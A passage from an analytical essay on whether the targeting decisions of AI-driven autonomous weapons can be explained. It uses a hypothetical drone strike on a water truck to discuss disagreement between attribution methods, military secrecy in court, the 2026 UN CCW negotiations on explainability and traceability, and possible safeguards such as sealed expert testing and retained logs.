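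An explanation also cannot include anything missing from its software's data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a medical program that attributes a disease to age because nobody recorded that the patient smoked. Similarly, an army could answer every question about the strike in terms of heat and shape, and never mention that the simulator contained no water trucks.

Before any strike, designers can also choose between equally good models, which can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. This matters less to an investigator, since only one policy was flying the drone.

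### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

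The researchers then compared six methods, which makes 15 pairs. Four were based on gradients. The other two were a sampling version of SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one in question. One of their measures is the proportion of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

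Another measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. For the truck, the marginal method ranks shape first, heat second and people third. The conditional method ranks shape and people equal first and heat last. With $k = 2$, the methods share one of their top two features, which gives 0.5, and their rank correlation is exactly 0.

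Real data gave a wide range of results:

- For a neural network trained on seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
- For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

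Krishna and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning policies. But the explanation methods they compared tended to disagree more when there were more features, and at least as much about neural networks as about simpler models. There is therefore little reason to expect more agreement about a drone's policy.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in heat, while SHAP compares the truck's heat with that of other vehicles. A court could be misled if it hears "heat was the most important factor" without learning what the expert measured.

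Practitioners have no accepted way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another group of 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An expert witness who picked a method out of habit would have trouble defending that choice under cross-examination.

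### Secrets inside secrets

The assumption that the other side cannot check the explanation holds more strongly for an army than for a bank. Bordt and colleagues note that rejected loan applicants could pool the bank's decisions and explanations. People near a drone strike have no such records to pool. The drone's weights and logs will usually be classified, because an enemy could use them to learn what it fails to recognise. The manufacturer may also claim the network as a trade secret.

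Deeks (2025) examines this problem in American national security in *The Double Black Box*. In a podcast episode of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks explains that the outer box is the secrecy that surrounds national security work, and the inner box is the AI system, which even its creators may not understand. Patel (2025) notes in a review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, that the agencies do most of this work in classified settings.

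Explaining the policy's decision about the truck takes both security clearance and expertise in neural networks. A judge with clearance could read the whole log and still not know why the policy gave striking a probability of 0.70. An expert in neural networks could investigate that but might not have clearance to see the log.

An army can publish a post-hoc explanation without publishing the network. Bordt and colleagues report that supporters count this as an advantage, but it also means that outsiders have to take the explanation on trust.

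Courts have sometimes trusted such claims too readily. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The government replied that the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold the report without the justices reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

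### At the International Criminal Court

The ICC has no jury and few fixed rules about which evidence its judges may consider. Under article 69 of the Rome Statute, they weigh how much an item proves against any prejudice to a fair trial, and the court's rules let them assess all evidence freely. The judges would therefore probably admit an army's explanation of the strike, and the parties would argue about how much weight it deserved.

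A recent ruling shows that the ICC is reluctant to set technical conditions in advance. In September 2026, lawyers for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, asked for an "expert verification" entry for open-source and user-generated evidence, as Millenas reported in *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence* (2026). The judges refused to require expert reports because these could cause "needless delay", according to Millenas's *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence* (2026). The ruling does not mean that the court would accept an analysis of a neural network without an expert, because such an analysis is much harder for a judge to assess than a video. The court's regulations allow the judges to appoint an expert or have both sides instruct one together.

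Under article 72, a state that considers a disclosure harmful to its national security must first seek a compromise with the court, such as a summary or a closed hearing. If the state still refuses, the judges may in some circumstances draw an inference about the missing fact. This is of limited help to a prosecutor, because the state is withholding the log and the individual on trial may have had no say in that decision.

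### In United States courts

American federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Courts-martial, which could try a soldier over the strike, have a similar rule.

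The rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it does not clearly cover an officer who presses a button, prints a saliency map and shows it to the court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal judiciary, tried to fill this gap with a new Rule 707. It would apply the same four requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Under a May 2026 version, the party would need an expert except in exceptional circumstances.

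Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May not to put the revised draft forward, and that in June the body above it sent the proposal back for more study. The American Bar Association had called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

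Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, to statements by AI. The committee considered the rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a network.

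The notes to the draft are still a useful guide to what a judge might ask about the truck, such as whether the developers validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether opposing parties and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the system's reliability has not been established. A party could overcome this by showing how the system learned and that it had a low error rate in tests.

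A replay could do well by these standards, since an expert can measure how often it reproduces logged decisions. A set of Shapley shares would do worse, because an error rate can't be stated without knowing the right answers, and Bordt and colleagues argue that there are generally no right answers for explanations.

Disagreement between attribution methods tends to help the defence, even if nobody acts in bad faith, because the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor who relies on an attribution has to persuade the court that it is right. The commander's lawyer may only need a second, equally credible attribution that supports a different explanation.

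### Possible safeguards

A court could require several methods to agree on a finding before accepting it. This would stop an army from presenting one unusual result, but the army could still choose which methods to include. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods are nearly the same. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. The impossibility result described earlier applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so they could agree and both be misleading about how the drone would behave.

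Developers can train a network so that explanation methods disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents this as a practical help to developers, but a court could no longer treat agreement between the methods as independent confirmation of an explanation of such a network.

Reporting only the findings that the methods share may also omit the point in dispute. The marginal and conditional methods both attribute the strike partly to shape, but they give different results for the people, so such a report would leave out the input that matters most for proportionality.

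Another safeguard is for the army to choose its explanation method before the drone flies. Suppose it could choose among 4 methods, 5 sets of comparison situations and 3 settings for each. It would then have $4 \times 5 \times 3 = 60$ possible explanations of one strike and could publish whichever looked best. If it had deposited its choice with an outside body before launch, it would have only one to publish. The deposit would have to specify every detail, including the comparison situations and which action to explain.

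This largely removes the freedom to choose after the event, but it does not make the chosen method correct. An army that knew its drone tended to attack hot vehicles could still pick a method beforehand that gave heat a small share. An outside body should therefore approve the choice, and both sides should be free to run other tests as long as they report all of them.

Letting independent experts examine the network in a secure room, and publish their findings but not the weights, would meet more of the objections. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner to ignore the owner's explanations and test the software directly, whether the examiner can only submit inputs and receive outputs or can also see the source code and training data. The experts could replay the decision about the truck with no people, with twenty people and with a cold engine, and report the probabilities. They would design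 the tests themselves, so the army's choice of method would no longer matter.

Replays would also largely avoid the problem that no single explanation is correct, because each one tests a precise question. The experts would still have to choose which questions to ask, and Bordt and colleagues say that more research is needed on what an examiner can establish this way. With full access, the experts could do more, such as retrain the policy with water trucks in the simulator, if they had the time and computing power.

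Sealed access works only if the experts have the right network and a genuine log. If the army runs the tests on its own computers and passes on the answers, the experts cannot tell which network produced them. The experts should run the network themselves and compare its weights with a fingerprint deposited before launch. Hash-chained logs would similarly help them check the recorded inputs.

The family would still have to trust people the army had cleared to enter the room. A court could reduce this problem by letting the family nominate one of the experts, and by making the army justify any refusal of clearance to a judge. A defendant would need an expert in the room too, since a fair trial includes the chance to challenge the evidence. If experts for the army and the family were both there and agreed in advance on which replays to run, the two sides would have the same numbers and could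 argue only about what they meant.

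## Should weapons whose decisions cannot be explained be forbidden?

A state could avoid many disputes over explanations by never fielding a weapon whose decisions nobody can explain. Governments came close to asking this of one another in 2026, when a UN draft called for autonomous weapons to be explainable. The chair of the talks removed the word the day before the participants adopted their report.

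### The UN drafts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a group of governmental experts (GGE) that decides by consensus, so any state can block proposed wording. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not contain the words "explainable" or "traceable", but it did require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law. Under such a rule, the army would have had to investigate the strike on the truck, but it could still have built a drone that kept no log.

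Two other provisions in that draft came closer to a ban. One prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Under the other, states were not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

By July 2026, paragraph 39(c) of the draft went further and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the way a weapon operates, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to preserve the draft, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked them to keep all four requirements.

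The group's final session began on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software, shows that states objected to different words for different reasons:

| Wording | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Türkiye: nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" | Switzerland: a state that cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot assess the harm to civilians |
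| Traceable | Israel: the standard is unclear, and so is its relation to IHL. The UK: the word overlaps with "explainable" | Pakistan: there can be no accountability without it |
| Explainable | Russia: the meaning is unclear. The United Arab Emirates: there is no agreed legal or technical definition. Both said the same of "predictable" and "traceable" | Pakistan: an effective investigation depends on it |
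| The whole clause | The United States: IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon | Ireland: states could reword the clause without deleting its concepts |

On 2 September, the UK suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable", according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable" in his revised draft the next morning.

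He made three other changes that would matter to an investigator. Under the July draft, states would ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch told the group that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new draft states would ensure only that the capabilities and limitations "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. The drone might satisfy the new wording if an expert could work out how it behaves, even if nobody in the army had tried.

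The revised draft also cut the words about investigation and reporting from the paragraph on internal mechanisms. Russia had called that paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. A British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer stated what the mechanisms were for.

Finally, in den Bosch removed the provision against making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some states would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations.

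Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal of the word "explainable", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate. The United States still preferred to delete the whole clause, and Israel supported it.

### Two definitions and one drone

Russia and the Emirates had a reasonable complaint about definitions. The UK told the group that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct an AI system's history, its data and the decision logic behind its outputs. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed limiting it to recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

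If the drone in the truck case had kept a complete log and investigators could replay the strike, it would be traceable by Nottingham's definition. It probably would not meet the UK's definition, because a replay returns 0.70 without revealing the logic that produced it.

Nottingham defined explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. An army could argue that it met this standard by testing the drone on a thousand water trucks and counting the strikes. The drone could therefore meet this definition of explainability and still be untraceable under another definition. If a treaty used either word without defining it, each army could choose the meaning that was easier to satisfy.

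### What governments agreed in September and November

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it a few days later to the committee preparing the convention's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records him telling the committee that the report requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". He did not mention explainability or traceability. His summary confirms that the report uses the weaker verb, "understood", but does not settle whether "traceable" remained in the text after the informal bargaining of the last two evenings.

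The agreed elements apply to any weapon that fits the report's characterisation of an autonomous weapon. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said on the record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that a weapon still counts if people choose a category of target and the system picks the objects within it. A drone sent to look for missile launchers would therefore be covered. According to EJIL: Talk!, a test based on capability could also cover sensors that might feed data to such a weapon, which could subject them to legal review.

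At the same meeting, Türkiye said it understood that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Outside investigators of the truck strike would need that code and data to retrain the policy or check what its simulator had contained.

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

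The review conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. The legal news service Jurist reported that on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

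### NATO, American and British policy

Several governments had already adopted similar wording as policy. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include "explainability and traceability", under which people should be able to understand AI applications to an appropriate degree. The Pentagon made "traceable" one of its AI principles in 2020. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons referred to those principles and required controls that trained operators could readily understand. British defence policy from 2022 required the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs.

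The American position in Geneva is compatible with this. A government can revise its own policy, but other states and courts could cite a UN text as evidence of what the law requires. The US delegation also proposed replacing the clause with one under which states would understand a weapon by testing how reliably it identifies, selects and engages targets.

None of these policies would clearly have prohibited the drone. Its crew could have understood the controls and known that it searched for launchers, and its engineers could have documented the training data. "Appropriate" understanding does not obviously require anyone to be able to explain why the drone's learned policy gave a particular truck 0.70.

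*Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Christie et al., 2023) examines the American and NATO principles and proposes acceptable limits on the scope of explainability and traceability. Some limit seems unavoidable, because nobody will explain all 36,000 decisions of a 20-minute flight. A rule could require explanations only of decisions to strike, but that would leave out the earlier choices that led the drone to the truck.

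### Can anyone control a weapon they do not understand?

The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states rule out autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The British advocacy group Article 36 holds that a user cannot lawfully control a weapon they do not understand.

In the truck case, the last human decision came at launch. If the person who made it did not know that a hot engine and a cylindrical tank could be enough to trigger a strike, they had no sound basis for judging whether attacks on that road would be lawful.

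The United States replies that the law governs attacks and has never required people to understand weapons for their own sake. A gunner can lawfully fire a shell without knowing the chemistry of the propellant, but does know roughly where the shell will land and how far the fragments will fly. A delegate speaking for Utrecht University and another institute told the group that predictability is implicit in existing law, because nobody can take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing the effects of an attack.

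This supports a duty to know what a weapon will do, but a duty to know why only in situations that testing has not covered. Suppose the simulator contained no water trucks. An engineer who could read the policy and found that it fired at anything hot and roughly cylindrical might have thought of tankers and added some to the simulator. A saliency map of a successful strike on a launcher probably would not have helped, since it would highlight the launch tube and look reassuring.

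The ICRC also proposes two restrictions that do not mention explanation. One would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the afternoon. That is a good reason, but the restriction would not have prevented the strike on the water truck, because the drone was already looking only for launchers and mistook the truck for one.

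The other would prohibit weapons that the presence of people can trigger. It may be hard to tell from a learned policy's specification whether it breaks this rule. If every launcher in training had a crew beside it, a policy could learn to treat people as a sign of a launcher, and their arrival could then trigger a strike that nobody intended. Inspectors would have to test for this by replaying scenes with and without people, so even a ban that concerns targets may depend on finding out what a network responds to.

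### When the explainable weapon makes more mistakes

Requiring explainability could also lead to deaths if it made weapons perform worse. Kwik and Van Engers argue in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) that the law of war calls for both performance and explainability, and that improving one can worsen the other.

Suppose an army can choose between two drones. In tests, one with an opaque network strikes 2 of every 100 water trucks it meets, and one with a readable decision tree strikes 5. Over 1,000 encounters, the opaque drone would strike 20 trucks and the readable one 50. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm appears to favour the opaque drone. If the army chose the readable one, it would find it hard to justify the 30 additional strikes to the drivers' families on the grounds that it could explain the weapon's decisions.

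However, the 2% holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the opaque drone's rate rises to 20% in unfamiliar conditions, while the readable one stays at 5% because people have checked its rules and restricted its use accordingly. If $p$ is the chance that the road differs from the tests in some way that matters, the two are equally dangerous when

$$0.02\,(1-p) + 0.20\,p = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

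Above one in six, the readable drone is safer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Someone who trusts the tests will want performance, and someone who expects war to keep producing situations that no tester thought of will want a policy they can read. A desert range and a busy civilian road could call for different weapons, which counts against a single rule for every use.

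The trade-off between readability and performance may also be smaller than it looks, since some readable policies have performed as well as neural networks on simpler tasks, and a fault that people can see is easier to repair.

### Predictable behaviour and trained crews

In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters rather than the people who use weapons, and that how well people and machines work together matters far more in the field. Explanations might even do harm if they lead operators to think the system is unlikely to make mistakes.

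A crew that had trained with the drone for months might have seen it dive at a fuel tanker on the practice range. They could then keep it away from a road full of tankers without knowing which inputs had caused the dive. Soldiers learn the habits of dogs and of one another in much the same way.

But the argument is weaker for a weapon that operates alone. Once the drone was in the air, the crew could use what they knew about it only through limits they had set before launch. Rare errors are also hard to learn about from experience. To be 95% confident that the drone strikes fewer than one water truck in 1,000, testers would need to watch it pass about 3,000 trucks without striking any, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. No crew will see that many in training, and the result would apply only to trucks and roads like the ones in the test.

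Türkiye's objection to the word "predictable" is relevant if the drone's software chooses at random. Nobody could then predict whether it would strike a vehicle to which it assigns 0.70, although its behaviour over many encounters may be very regular. A strict reading of "predictable" would forbid such a drone. "Adequately predictable" might allow it, but someone would have to decide what rate of mistaken strikes is adequate.

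Wood's argument concerns the people who deploy weapons. One could accept it and still want explanations after a death, because an investigator has more in common with a troubleshooter than with an operator.

### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box* that human decisions are opaque too. If a pilot had bombed the water truck, he might have said that it looked like a launcher. That might be true, or it might be an explanation he formed afterwards and sincerely believed. Investigators could not put him back in the same situation, but with the truck's engine cold, to see whether he still attacked. They could run that test repeatedly on the drone's network, provided that the log and the weights survived, so in this respect the network is easier to examine than the pilot.

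Armies have always relied on human decisions that cannot be fully explained, so the lack of a full explanation is not enough on its own to rule out acting on a decision. Unexplained decisions by weapons may still deserve different treatment from those made by people.

A court can ask the pilot what he saw and why he did not circle again, compare his answers with the radio traffic and his crew's testimony, and watch how he responds when they conflict. His answers matter legally because what he believed about the truck bears directly on his guilt. If he lied or did not care what he hit, the court can punish him, and other pilots will hear of it. An army can withdraw or retrain a network, which may prevent the next strike but does not punish anyone.

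People also know a great deal about how other people behave. A commander can assume that even a pilot he has never met will hold fire after reading the name of a water company on the door. Nobody can safely assume this of a policy that learned from rewards, because it may never have learned to use the lettering. Every drone with the same weights also has the same fault, whereas a pilot's lapse may be his alone.

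Even without a pilot, someone could still be questioned and punished, such as the officer who approved the drone or the one who launched it. Türkiye told the group that the law has not settled which individual is responsible when a system selects the target itself. In den Bosch replied that this difficulty was why the drafts included terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability. If nobody can reconstruct what the drone did, there is little to question the officer about.

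### A ban on unexplainable decisions, or a duty to test and record

A ban that required a faithful account of why each strike happened would exclude the drone and practically every weapon that uses a large network to choose its targets, which some people would welcome. But if any explanation were enough, no weapon would be excluded, because an army can always produce a saliency map. The words that states discussed, such as "adequately" and "sufficiently", set a standard between these two, and whoever reviews the weapon must decide whether an explanation is good enough.

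The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is a better rule than a ban on weapons whose decisions cannot be explained. In the case of the truck, it would depend on whether the army had tested the drone on the kinds of civilian vehicles that used the road, and on what the tests had found. If the army had never tested it on a water truck, it would have had trouble showing that it could anticipate the drone's effects on that road. Reviewers could check this without deciding what counts as an explanation.

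It would not preserve any evidence, however. To do that, the Utrecht delegate had proposed a sentence under which states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. It was meant for the paragraph on investigations, which the chair cut back the following morning. Of all the wording that states heard that week, the delegate's sentence would have most helped someone trying to find out why the drone fired. Engineers already know how to build a recorder for these logs, and an inspector could verify before launch that it works. But the sentence used only the word "should", and it would have left the log with the army.
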